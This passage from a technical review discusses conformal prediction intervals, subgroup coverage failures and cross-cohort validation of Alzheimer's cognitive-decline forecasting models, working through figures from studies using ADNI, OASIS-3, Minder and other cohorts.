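Several newer methods address the problem directly, though mostly for diagnosis. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *PRA-PoE* that models can become overconfident when they rely on artificial values. Their method gives less weight to more uncertain values. *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* leaves missing data types unfilled and assigns each one a high initial uncertainty.

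Nguyen and colleagues instead train their model, GRIP, on several random fills for each gap. During training, a second network uses the patient's diagnosis to check whether each fill is plausible, since a missing scan from someone with Alzheimer's should show more atrophy than one from a healthy person. The final model does not take the diagnosis as input. In AIBL, GRIP's calibration error was at most about half that of the other neural networks, even after the researchers recalibrated all of them. This is better evidence than NITROGEN's adjustment provides, but it too concerns current diagnoses.

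For forecasts of a score, Zaffran and colleagues offer a more direct solution based on *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of intervals from a model's errors on held-out patients. If a new patient has no spinal-fluid result, their method hides that result for the held-out patients too, forecasts their scores again, and sets the width from the new, larger errors. In the tau example, this would widen the interval from ±3.3 to about ±4.1 points.

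The method assumes that data are missing purely by chance. If a clinic omits the spinal-fluid test for its frailest patients, hiding healthier patients' results won't reproduce the errors for the frail ones. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) combines multiple imputation with a reweighting of the held-out patients to remove this assumption. Its intervals were also narrower than those of earlier methods. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) adjusts the intervals using the pattern of gaps, without imputation.

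## Intervals with guaranteed average coverage, and the patients they miss

Many of the intervals described so far had the wrong coverage because they relied on a model's own estimate of its errors. Conformal prediction, which Zaffran and colleagues adapted for missing data, uses the model's errors on held-out patients instead. It mathematically guarantees average coverage for any model, even a poor one. But coverage can be much lower than average in some groups, and in Alzheimer's research these are often the sickest patients.

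### Setting the width from past errors

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the simplest version, called split conformal prediction:

1. Divide the patients at random into a training set and a calibration set, and train the model on the training set only.
2. Forecast the score of each calibration patient and record the size of the error, whatever its direction.
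3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and find the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the acceptable share of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Give each new patient an interval that extends by that error on either side of the forecast.

Suppose a model forecasts MMSE scores two years ahead, and its errors for 19 calibration patients are, in points:

0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.6, 4.2, 6.5

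For a 90% interval, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th error is 4.2, so a new patient with a forecast of 24 gets an interval from 19.8 to 28.2. A 95% interval uses the 19th error, 6.5, and runs from 17.5 to 30, the top of the scale.

The proof depends on how the new patient's error, which is still unknown, ranks alongside the 19 known ones. If she resembles the calibration patients, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case her score lies inside the interval. The proof doesn't require a bell curve or an accurate model, but a poor model has large calibration errors and therefore wide intervals.

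In general, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the coverage satisfies

1 − α ≤ P(score inside interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit on coverage holds only if no two errors are equal. If a model forecast MMSE scores in whole points, many errors would be equal, and coverage could exceed the limit.

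The counting argument works only if the new patient is like the calibration patients. The formal assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling all the patients, including the new one, would not change the probabilities. It fails if a clinic's patients are older or more ill than the research volunteers, or if the clinic orders different tests. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) gives an example from a hospital dataset called GOSSIS, where coverage was 90% overall but only 82% in a group of patients with few missing values. Hospitals run more tests on people who are seriously ill, which may be why coverage was lower for these well-documented patients.

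The basic method gives every patient an interval of the same width. If the model also outputs a standard deviation for each patient, one can divide each calibration error by it before sorting. The interval is then the forecast plus or minus q standard deviations, where q is the k-th smallest of these ratios. This could have corrected the dropout intervals of Mobeirek and Mao, which extended 1.9 MMSE points either side of the forecast and contained 75% of scores. If the errors followed a bell curve, conformal prediction would have widened the intervals to about 2.7 points either side. Another version starts with a model that predicts a low and a high quantile, then moves both outwards or inwards by the same amount. Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer this version, and it suits MMSE forecasts close to 30 because the two ends need not be equally far from the central forecast.

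### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% is partly an average over calibration sets. A clinic has only one calibration set, and if its errors happen to be small, all of the clinic's intervals will be too narrow. For independent patients, the coverage that one calibration set produces has a standard deviation of about

√(α(1 − α) / (n + 2))

With the 19 calibration patients above, true coverage has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points and about an 8% chance of being below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration patients, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%, but few Alzheimer's cohorts are large enough to set aside that many.

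The guarantee also averages over patients. Imagine that 80% of a clinic's patients are healthy and have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, while 20% have dementia and errors with a standard deviation of 3. One width for everybody has to be ±2.4 points to reach 90% coverage:

0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 57% = 90%

The intervals would contain nearly all the healthy people's scores and little more than half of the others'. The guarantee would still hold.

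The obvious solution is to calibrate each group separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. In this example, it gives intervals of ±1.6 points for healthy people and ±4.9 for people with dementia, with 90% coverage in both groups. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every combination of age, genes and test results. Researchers therefore have to choose the groups, and each group needs enough patients for calibration.

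### An earlier step: predicting conversion from MCI

Medical researchers were slow to adopt the method. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, a review based on a search in April 2021, found only 14 relevant papers. Pereira, Cardoso and colleagues, one of the groups it covers, used demographic data and neuropsychological tests to predict whether 402 people with MCI in a Lisbon cohort would develop dementia within four years (*Targeting the uncertainty of predictions at patient-level using an ensemble of classifiers*, 2020).

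For a yes-or-no outcome, conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of an interval. The set can contain "dementia", "no dementia", both, or occasionally neither, and it includes the true outcome with the stated probability. A set with both answers is always correct but uninformative. With a simple classifier called naive Bayes, 39% of the patients got a single answer at 80% confidence, 19% at 90%, and 8% at 95%.

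At 90% confidence, the single answers correctly identified 92% of the people who developed dementia and 96% of those who did not. The guarantee does not ensure this accuracy, because it averages over all patients, and a prediction that gives both answers is always correct. If 80 patients in 100 get both answers, all ten permitted errors could fall on the other 20, and half of the single answers would be wrong.

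Pereira and colleagues then combined conformal predictions from several classifiers and kept the most certain answer for each patient. This raised the share of patients with a usable answer from 19% to 28% at the 90% level, and the same rules gave similar results for 265 people in ADNI. They describe the combination as having guaranteed validity, but this doesn't follow, because picking the most certain of several answers also tends to pick the overconfident ones.

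A more recent preprint, *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026), calibrates separately for people who later developed dementia and those who didn't. This can work even when the proportion who convert changes, if the people within each outcome group stay alike. Just over half of its training patients from ADNI's first phase converted, compared with 18% of the test patients from later phases. The underlying probabilities did less well, with a calibration slope of 2.06. The preprint describes this as overconfidence, but a slope above 1 normally indicates underconfidence, meaning that the probabilities are not extreme enough.

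### Brain volumes at irregular visits

A forecast for a single date is simpler than one for several years of visits. Earlier conformal methods for whole trajectories assumed that all patients attend at the same times, but in practice their visit times vary. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37 of 2,200 people had scans at 3, 7, 9 and 12 months.

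The models predicted the volumes of the hippocampus and the ventricles, not MMSE scores. They used demographic and clinical data and the volumes of 145 brain regions at the first visit. The participants came from ADNI and the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging.

The main idea is to give each calibration patient one error score for the whole trajectory. At every visit, the researchers divide the forecast error by the model's stated standard deviation for that date, and they keep the largest ratio. Suppose a woman had scans at 7, 15 and 40 months, with errors of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40 and stated standard deviations of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Her ratios are 1.0, 2.0 and 1.6, so her score is 2.0. The usual sorting of scores then gives a multiplier R, and a new patient's band is

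forecast at time t ± R × stated standard deviation at time t

The band is defined for every month, so the patient can come back at any time. The aim is for 90% of patients to have *all* their measurements inside the band.

The researchers applied this conformal step to five kinds of model, using about 400 calibration patients and ten random splits of the data. Without it, the bands from Monte Carlo dropout, a resampled ensemble and quantile regression contained fewer than 90% of trajectories, while those from two models based on Gaussian processes contained more. The conformal step widened the bands from the first three models and narrowed those from the other two, which brought coverage close to 90% for all five.

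Everyone gets the same multiplier, but people with many visits have more chances to fall outside the band. Coverage is therefore probably lower for them and higher than necessary for people with few visits. Reporting coverage by number of visits would be useful.

Tassopoulou and colleagues checked coverage by sex, race, education, diagnosis and number of APOE ε4 copies for the better Gaussian-process model. With one multiplier for everybody, the hippocampal bands fell short of 90% coverage in most groups, including people with MCI, people with two ε4 copies and Asian participants. According to an appendix, they fell short in every group. If so, overall coverage must also have been slightly below 90%, since men and women together make up the whole sample, and part of the shortfall is not specific to any group. The ventricle bands did better, already reaching 90% for women, Black and Asian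 participants, people with less education and those without ε4.

Separate multipliers brought coverage to 90% in every group. The bands widened least in the groups that already had enough coverage. But the evidence for the smallest groups is limited. The sample included 161 people with two ε4 copies and 87 Asian participants, so a typical split would have about 16 Asian participants for calibration and nine for testing.

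Tassopoulou and colleagues also used the bands to identify people with MCI who would progress to Alzheimer's disease. The usual marker is the predicted yearly loss of hippocampal volume. They calculated this loss from the lower edge of the band instead of the forecast, which gives a more pessimistic rate. For the dropout model with conformal bands, the share of progressors identified rose from 74.0% to 91.5%. They present this gain as evidence of clinical value.

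The gain looks much smaller given how many people the rule selects. Of the 720 people with MCI, 258 progressed. The rule found about 236 of them, but only 39.5% of the people it selected were progressors, so it must have selected nearly 600 people, or 83% of the total. Selecting 600 people at random would have found about 214 progressors. The pessimistic rate was also worse than the ordinary forecast at ranking people by risk, with an area under the curve of 0.526 compared with 0.608. Random guessing would score 0.5. Short follow-up may be one reason, because a band has some width even after a few months, and dividing that width by a short time gives a steep rate of loss for almost anyone.

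### Too few patients, or larger errors

The Tassopoulou study showed that population-wide bands can under-cover some groups. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* and found that calibrating each group separately can make matters worse.

The researchers used data from 400 people in ADNI and 658 in OASIS-3 to forecast 12, 24 and 48 months ahead from a single visit. The ADNI forecasts covered 26 markers: ten for amyloid, ten for tau, four for the loss of brain tissue, and two for cognition. A visit counted as covered only if every available marker was inside its band. If the markers were independent, each band would need 99.6% coverage for all 26 markers to fall inside their bands 90% of the time. The bands are therefore very wide for any one marker, and the main results don't show how often the MMSE score alone was inside its band. The method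 can produce a joint band for just the MMSE and the CDR-SB, which would be more useful in a clinic, but those results are in a supplement.

For each of eight characteristics, they named the highest-risk group before looking at coverage, such as people with an MMSE score below 24 or a CDR-SB above 4. (They added men for the ninth characteristic, sex, which has no obvious direction of risk.)

Rarity causes the failures of per-group calibration. With nine calibration patients and a target of 95%, the recipe asks for error number ⌈10 × 0.95⌉ = 10, and there are only nine. The textbook answer is an infinitely wide interval. Zhong and colleagues use the largest available error instead, and the new patient's error is then smaller than that with a probability of

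k / (n + 1) = 9/10 = 90%

With a 95% target, nine calibration patients give 90% coverage, four give 80%, and one gives 50%. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration patients, and a 90% interval needs at least nine. Measured coverage followed the formula closely across more than a thousand small groups. By the same rule, 16 Asian calibration participants in the Tassopoulou study would be enough for a 90% band but too few for the 95% and 99% bands that its appendix also reports.

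Population-wide bands are calibrated on plenty of patients, but they cover too few patients in groups whose errors are larger than average, as in the dementia example above. More data cannot help, because the band would still be the right width for the average patient. Among the larger groups in the study, coverage tended to be lower where the group's relative errors were larger (correlation −0.83).

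There is a limit to how badly a large group can do under a population-wide band. Even if everyone else had 100% coverage, the shortfall of a group that makes up a share π of the population could not exceed

α(1 − π) / π

For a 90% band, coverage can fall short by up to 10 percentage points in a group that makes up half of the population, 40 points in a fifth, and 90 points in a tenth, which would leave that tenth with no coverage. Small groups are therefore at risk under both methods.

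Rarity is a bigger problem at a 95% coverage target than at 90%, because the higher target requires more calibration patients. Larger errors, however, were a bigger problem at 90%, where the population-wide band is narrower.

### The repair and what it costs

Zhong and colleagues combine three measures:

1. *Separate calibration.* Each group gets a width based on its own errors.
2. *Pooling.* The researchers divide the patients into ten parts. To calibrate forecasts for one part, they use the errors from the other nine, each from a model that had not trained on the patient in question. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group and forecast date from about 17 to 78.
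3. *A minimum width.* No group's band can be narrower than the population-wide one.

This doesn't require retraining the models, but it weakens the guarantee because the errors now come from several models with overlapping training data. For a 90% target, the guaranteed average coverage falls to a little under 80%, though actual coverage was much higher.

The table shows joint coverage of all available markers in ADNI, with a 90% target. The forecasts come from a normalising flow, a neural network that learns the joint distribution of the markers. The widths are relative to a population-wide band calibrated on the pooled data.

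| High-risk group | Test visits | Population-wide band | Separate bands | Repaired bands | Width of repaired bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE ε4 | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% | 1.6 |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% | 1.2 |
| CDR-SB above 4 | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 2.1 |
| MMSE below 24 | 45 | 88.9% | 71.1% | 88.9% | 1.6 |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 1.4 |
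| 12 years of education or less | 56 | 91.1% | 83.9% | 92.9% | 1.2 |
| Non-White | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 1.0 |

The worst figures come from calibrating each group separately without pooling. The 55.6% coverage for people with two ε4 copies is what the formula predicts with one or two calibration patients. Numbers that small are plausible, since each split had only about 73 calibration patients, and the researchers divided them by group and again by forecast date.

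For people with a CDR-SB above 4, the repair more than doubled the interval's width. The same factor would widen an MMSE interval of ±4 points to ±8.4, which spans more than half the scale. A doctor could reasonably conclude that the model's forecast is of little use for such a patient, but a wide interval is still better than a narrow one that misses the true score too often.

The improvements rest on very few visits. For the same group, the rise from 82.5% to 90.0% means 36 visits inside the band instead of 33. For people with an MMSE score below 24, the repaired band was nearly 50% wider than the population-wide one but contained the same number of visits, 40 of 45. Their coverage did not change at the 95% target either. The population-wide band had already come close to its intended coverage in this group.

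Pooling without separate calibration lowered the population-wide band's coverage for people with a high CDR-SB from 82.5% to 75.0%, because rounding up in the small calibration sets had made the earlier bands slightly wider. This supports the claim that more data cannot correct a mismatch in the size of errors. The full repair covered six more of the 40 visits than the pooled band did.

Across both cohorts and both forecasting models, the repair raised coverage in the high-risk groups by an average of 4.3 percentage points compared with population-wide bands. An existing method that adjusts for groups with a separate optimisation gave almost the same coverage, but its bands were wider for the clinical groups. With the normalising flow and a 95% target, for example, its median band width was 1.68, compared with 1.42 for the repair.

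### How often population-wide bands fail

The abstract of the Zhong paper attributes failures in 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, cohort, model and target to population-wide bands. The main text gives the same number but attributes the failures to "a standard recipe". It also reports that population-wide bands fell short for 44% of high-risk groups and separate bands for 71%. These figures conflict, since 57 of 68 is 84%.

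The results for the normalising flow suggest an explanation. They include 34 combinations, so 44% and 71% correspond to 15 and 24 combinations. At least one of the two methods failed in 28, and a similar count for the other model would bring the total to about 57. The number in the abstract therefore probably includes failures of either method, and population-wide bands alone seem to have failed about half that often.

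Even the 44% is hard to interpret, because the study counts any coverage more than one percentage point below the target as a failure. With 45 independent test visits, a perfectly calibrated 90% band would fail by this standard about 47% of the time. Larger groups are less likely to fail by chance, but chance could still explain a good share of the failures.

The size of the shortfall is more convincing. In groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity, coverage of the population-wide intervals averaged 6.1 percentage points below target (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). MMSE scores seem to be noisier in people with dementia, which fits with this result.

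The average shortfall was zero across groups defined by sex, age, education or race, but coverage was about five points below target for people aged 80 or over and about five points above it for non-White participants in ADNI. The figure for non-White participants is little reassurance for minority patients, because it comes from only 60 people and combines groups that may have little in common.

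### Patients in more than one group

An 82-year-old woman with two copies of ε4 and an MMSE score of 22 belongs to four of the high-risk groups, because the study has one group for ε4 carriers and another for people with two copies. Each group has its own band, and the study doesn't establish which one her doctor should use. The widest band would be the cautious choice, but even that may be too narrow if the risks add up.

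The population-wide 90% band appears to cover too few visits for ADNI participants who carried ε4 and had a CDR-SB above 4. It covered 14 of their 22 visits (63.6%). Calibrating by ε4 status alone raised this to 16 visits (72.7%). Calibrating on the combination of ε4 status and CDR-SB, along with the other two measures, raised it to 19 (86.4%), at 2.2 times the width.

The minimum width matters more for such combinations, although the evidence is slight. For ε4 carriers with an MMSE score below 24, it raised coverage at the 95% target from 89.3% to 92.9%, which means one more of the 28 visits was covered.

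For ε4 carriers with a high CDR-SB, a typical calibration set had 12 visits even after pooling. The formula gives a coverage of 12/13, or 92%, for a band set by the largest of 12 errors. A 95% band for these patients would require more patients like them or an assumption about how large the forecast errors can get.

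## Carrying a model from one cohort to another

The conformal guarantee holds only if new patients resemble those in the calibration set. Patients at an ordinary memory clinic often don't resemble ADNI's volunteers, so a model needs *external validation*, which means testing it on a cohort that wasn't used to build it. Two studies from 2026 tested MMSE forecasts this way, and their results appear to conflict. R² fell by as much as 45% in the new cohort in one study, but by only 7% in the other.

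### A random forest moved between ADNI and OASIS-3

Hüppi and colleagues predicted how many points per year people's MMSE and CDR-SB scores would change. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were 35 MRI brain measurements and 48 other variables, such as age, diagnosis, APOE variants, health conditions and cognitive test scores. To test within a cohort, they trained on a random 80% of people, tested on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. To test across cohorts, they trained on everyone in one cohort and tested on everyone in the other.

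| Trained on | Tested on | MMSE change, all inputs (R²) | MMSE change, no MRI (R²) | MMSE change, MRI alone (R²) | CDR-SB change, all inputs (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | ADNI | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| OASIS-3 | OASIS-3 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| OASIS-3 | ADNI | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ADNI | OASIS-3 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.15 | 0.31 |

For the MMSE, MRI clearly improves the predictions only within OASIS-3, although the paper emphasises the benefit of MRI. When the model was moved from ADNI to OASIS-3, adding MRI raised the average error from 0.48 to 0.53 points a year.

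Most of the inputs were unnecessary. A model with only the 15 most useful inputs from the training cohort had the same R² for the MMSE in the new cohort as the model with all the inputs, 0.26 in ADNI and 0.18 in OASIS-3. In both cohorts, these 15 included the first MMSE score, a questionnaire about everyday activities, word fluency, parts of two other cognitive tests, and the volume of the right hippocampus. More training data from the same cohort would probably not have helped, because performance levelled off before 600 people.

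Hüppi and colleagues drew each person's line of decline from the first MMSE score, so a first score that was high by chance makes the line steeper. This gives that score an advantage as a predictor. Part of the R² therefore reflects regression to the mean, which a model can predict in any cohort.

The result for MRI alone looks like a complete failure, since a negative R² means that forecasting the test cohort's average for everyone would have been better. But people in ADNI lost 0.67 points a year on average, and people in OASIS-3 lost only 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.93. If someone forecast ADNI's average for everyone in OASIS-3, the result would be

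R² = −(0.67 − 0.32)² / 0.93² = −0.14

The MRI model achieved almost exactly this. Its forecasts may have been too pessimistic overall but still ranked people usefully. In the opposite direction, the same mistake makes the result only 0.05 worse, because rates of decline vary more in ADNI. That could be one reason why models transferred better from OASIS-3 to ADNI than the other way round.

Hüppi and colleagues tested whether the different rates of decline explained the loss by choosing test patients whose rates matched those in the training cohort. For the model trained on ADNI, R² mostly improved but the average error got worse. For the model trained on OASIS-3, the opposite happened. They concluded that rates of decline cannot be the only cause. The test is hard to interpret because selecting patients this way also changes how much their outcomes vary, which affects both measures. A clinic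 could not use this selection as a remedy, because it would need to know how its patients were going to decline before choosing them.

### Errors by group

Errors in the new cohort were larger for people with MCI or dementia, older people, men, and people with more copies of APOE ε4. The model trained on OASIS-3 forecast MMSE change in ADNI with an average error of 0.79 points a year overall and 1.07 among people with MCI or Alzheimer's disease. That implies an error of only about 0.3 points a year for healthy people, who are easy to forecast because their scores hardly change.

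The same model forecast a worsening CDR-SB for 30% of the people with MCI whose score improved. Among people who improved, men were slightly more likely than women to get a forecast of decline. Hüppi and colleagues report errors by group only for models used in a new cohort, so it is unclear whether the move reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others or whether those groups were always harder to forecast.

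### What the move would do to an interval

Hüppi and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for individual patients, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their errors still allow a rough calculation of what would have happened to an interval. Within OASIS-3, the RMSE for MMSE change was 0.75 points a year, so a 90% interval based on a bell curve would be ±1.23 points. In ADNI the same model had an RMSE of 1.40, and the coverage of that interval would be

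2Φ(1.23 / 1.40) − 1 = 62%

An interval based on the errors within ADNI would be ±2.2 points. In OASIS-3, where that model's RMSE was 0.85, the same interval would cover 99% of outcomes. These figures are approximate because the real errors include more extreme values than a bell curve would.

R² would have been a poor guide to interval coverage. It fell more when the model moved from ADNI to OASIS-3, where the intervals would have been too wide, than when it moved from OASIS-3 to ADNI, where they would have missed more than a third of the outcomes. Hariharan's study reported higher epistemic uncertainty in OASIS-3 but did not measure coverage there.

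### The Minder model and its 7% drop

*Predicting rates of cognitive and functional decline in Alzheimer's disease* (Fogel, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) used data from Minder, a British study whose staff visit participants at home, to predict a person's MMSE score 12 months ahead. The inputs were age, sex, other illnesses, and individual answers on the MMSE and ADAS-Cog. The model was an elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks the weights of less useful inputs.

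The study used 79 one-year records from 40 people for its MMSE model and the other 74 of its 153 records for a separate model of everyday activities. Fogel and colleagues then tested the MMSE model on 741 one-year records from 379 ADNI participants.

| MMSE score after 12 months | Minder | ADNI |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | 1.84 | 2.19 |
| Mean squared error | 5.60 | 8.01 |

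R² fell by 7%, but the mean squared error rose by 43%. R² hid most of this because later scores varied more in ADNI.

These R² values are also for the score itself, which is easier to predict than the change in Hüppi's study. In the ADNI records, the average change was a loss of 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Suppose someone ignored everything except the last score and subtracted 1.7 points, the average loss in Minder. The mean squared error in ADNI would be

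2.8² + (1.7 − 1.3)² = 8.0

In ADNI, the model's error was 8.01, which is no better than subtracting the same number from everyone's score. Its R² for change was 1 − 8.01/2.8² = −0.02, while the same calculation for Minder gives 0.38. Whatever the model had learned about individual differences in Minder therefore did not carry over to ADNI. The Minder result is uncertain because each test set contained only about eight people. Fogel and colleagues also capped the most extreme changes, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

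The two studies' results are largely compatible. Hüppi's model kept some ability to predict who would decline faster, while the Minder model apparently lost it. Hüppi's task was easier in one respect, because a line through several years of scores is less noisy than a single later score. Hüppi and colleagues compare their error of 1.07 with Fogel's 2.19 and warn that the inputs were different. The difference in predicted outcomes probably matters at least as much, because even a perfect forecast of a single MMSE score would miss by about 1.1 points on average in people with MCI.

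Fogel and colleagues do not give intervals for individual forecasts either. Their 95% confidence interval of 1.64 to 2.04 points describes the uncertainty in the model's average error within Minder, not how far one patient's score might be from the forecast.

### Five models in three more cohorts

In *Cross-Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) trained five models on ADNI and tested them on OASIS-3 and on cohorts from Australia and Singapore. The models included Frog, the winner of TADPOLE, and a version of Frog that replaced its decision trees with a neural network. Another model, AD Course Map, assumes that each measurement follows an S-shaped curve whose timing and speed differ between people. The models used the first half of each person's visits to forecast the second half.

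| Cohort | Mean first MMSE (standard deviation) | Dementia at first visit | MMSE error, neural network (points) | MMSE error, AD Course Map (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 27.4 (2.6) | 18% | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| AIBL, Australia | 28.0 (2.8) | 9% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| OASIS-3 | 28.3 (2.5) | 15% | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| MACC, Singapore | 21.6 (6.0) | 38% | 2.70 | 2.49 |

The models had smaller errors in Australia than in ADNI, presumably because most of the Australians were healthy. The errors were larger in Singapore, but scores there also varied much more. The neural network could still separate the diagnoses in Singapore, and did so slightly better than in ADNI (an area under the curve of 0.958 against 0.946). Measuring how much the move itself affected accuracy would require a comparison model trained in Singapore, as Hüppi and colleagues had for each of their cohorts.

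A good result in ADNI, even in an open contest, did not identify the model that would perform best in other cohorts. The five models had MMSE errors between 1.82 and 1.98 points in ADNI and between 2.49 and 2.98 in Singapore. The original Frog model was the worst of the five at forecasting diagnosis in OASIS-3, with an area under the curve of 0.70.

AD Course Map had the lowest MMSE error in Singapore. *Forecasting individual progression trajectories in Alzheimer's disease* (2023) had already tested it on more than 4,600 patients from four continents and reported no bias by sex or location. This is the strongest claim that any of these models generalizes, and Zhang's MMSE results are broadly consistent with it.

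### Who takes part in ADNI

ADNI's designers wanted participants like those in drug trials. According to Aisen, Donohue and colleagues (2024) in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core*, the first phase required an MMSE score of 24 to 30 for healthy people and people with MCI, 20 to 26 for people with dementia, and good general health for everyone. A model trained on these volunteers therefore has little data from people who had severe dementia or other serious illnesses at entry.

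The rules for MCI also required a clear memory deficit, so ADNI's first MCI group was probably more advanced than those in many observational studies. About 16% of them progressed to dementia each year, compared with the 10% to 15% most often reported elsewhere. A model fitted to this rate would overestimate how often milder cases progress.

ADNI has become more diverse over time, but most of its long follow-up comes from the earlier phases.

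| Share of participants | ADNI, first phase | ADNI, third phase | ADNI, all phases | US adults 65 and over (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93.0% | 78.3% | 87.9% | 76% (non-Hispanic) |
| Black | 4.8% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 2.3% | 8.4% | 5.0% | 9% |

The population figures are from *Quantification of race/ethnicity representation in Alzheimer's disease neuroimaging research in the USA*. They include all older adults, so they understate the gap for people with dementia. According to commonly quoted estimates, older Black Americans have about twice the risk of dementia that older White Americans have, and older Hispanic Americans have about one and a half times the risk. Applied to the population figures, those ratios imply that about 16% of people with dementia are Black and 12% are Hispanic, more than twice their shares in ADNI.

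Other research cohorts have similar gaps. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* (2026) found that in 9 of 24 datasets, more than 80% of participants were White. In its fourth phase, ADNI aims to recruit 50–60% of new participants from under-represented groups, according to *Artificial intelligence-based biomarkers for the diagnosis and treatment of neurological conditions* (2026). Their long-term outcomes will not be available for years.

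The difference in education is larger still. ADNI participants have had 16.1 years of schooling on average. *Differences in cohort study data affect external validation of artificial intelligence models* (Birkenbihl, Emon and colleagues, 2020) compared ADNI with AddNeuroMed, a cohort from six European sites. Among people with dementia, the average was 15.2 years in ADNI and 9.4 in AddNeuroMed. AddNeuroMed's patients are probably closer to those of many European clinics, although they are not a random sample of the population either. Since education affects MMSE scores, a score of 25 may reflect different stages of disease in the two cohorts.

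### The mix of diagnoses

Half of Hüppi's ADNI sample had MCI, compared with 2% of the OASIS-3 sample. A model given each person's diagnosis can adjust for some of this difference, but a model that uses only brain scans cannot, and its predictions will tend to reflect how often a moderately small hippocampus indicated disease in the training cohort.

A model can still do poorly in a cohort with a similar mix, though. *Individualized prediction of clinical progression to dementia using plasma biomarkers* tested models from the Amsterdam Dementia Cohort, where 39% of people with MCI progressed to dementia during follow-up. It measured performance with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the person who progresses first. The C-index was 0.77 to 0.81 in the French MEMENTO cohort, where only 17% progressed, but 0.55 to 0.56, hardly better than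 guessing, in the Australian AIBL cohort, where 42% progressed. The Australians were about ten years older than the Amsterdam patients, but they were also older than the French, so age is at best part of the explanation.

The diagnosis "dementia" can also mean different things across cohorts. Hüppi's OASIS-3 sample included several types of dementia, while ADNI recruited only people whose dementia was attributed to Alzheimer's. In Singapore, about a fifth of the dementia cases in Zhang's study were not classed as Alzheimer's disease, but excluding them did not change the overall ranking of the models. Even ADNI's clinical diagnoses are imperfect, since early PET scans showed no raised amyloid in about a quarter of its participants with mild dementia and 45% of those with MCI.

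### Scanners, laboratories and tests

Two scanners can give different volumes for the same hippocampus, and so can two versions of the software that measures it. According to *Predicting Continuous Cognitive Decline* (Hüppi, Langer and Vieira, 2026), an earlier version of Hüppi's paper, the OASIS-3 scans all came from Siemens machines, while ADNI also used Philips and GE scanners. The team also processed the two cohorts with different versions of the same software. These scanner and software differences could have contributed to the failure of MRI alone, but the study did not separate their effects from those of differences between the people in the two cohorts.

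Processing every scan with the same software may not be enough to keep a model accurate in a new cohort. Zhang and colleagues used one software version for all scans, but the neural network's average error for ventricle size rose from 0.19% of skull volume in ADNI to 0.41% in OASIS-3. Longer follow-up in OASIS-3 may explain some of the increase.

Some brain measurements transfer to a new cohort better than others. *CogStrat* (2026) predicted which healthy older people would develop cognitive impairment. In an outside cohort, the model with hippocampal volume had a C-index of 0.716, close to the 0.734 of the model with clinical data alone. The C-index of the model with PET scans of glucose use fell from 0.721 to 0.637.

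Differences between laboratory test kits create a similar problem. *An integrated CSF-serum biomarker model for predicting clinical progression in Alzheimer's disease* (2026) used one kit for spinal fluid in its own patients, while ADNI had used another, and the two kits give different absolute values. If a model's threshold for high tau is based on one kit, it may be wrong for every result from the other.

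Cognitive tests differ too. Minder used a 14-item version of the ADAS-Cog and ADNI a 13-item version, so Fogel and colleagues reduced both to the 11-item version. During the pandemic, Minder's staff also did some assessments by telephone or online. Hüppi and colleagues discarded 18 of their original 66 non-MRI inputs because too many values were missing in one cohort or the other.

Such compromises can make a model less accurate even in its original cohort. Birkenbihl and colleagues' model predicted the time to a dementia diagnosis with a C-index of 0.86 in ADNI. The C-index fell to 0.83 when they restricted the model to measurements also available in AddNeuroMed, and to 0.81 when they applied it to AddNeuroMed itself. But only 30 of the 244 people in AddNeuroMed developed dementia, so the 0.81 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, and the true loss from moving the model could be much larger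 or zero.

### Dropout and death

Aisen and colleagues report that 5–10% of ADNI participants leave each year. At that rate, 23–41% leave within five years. If the people who leave were declining faster than those who stay, the remaining data make the disease look slower than it is.

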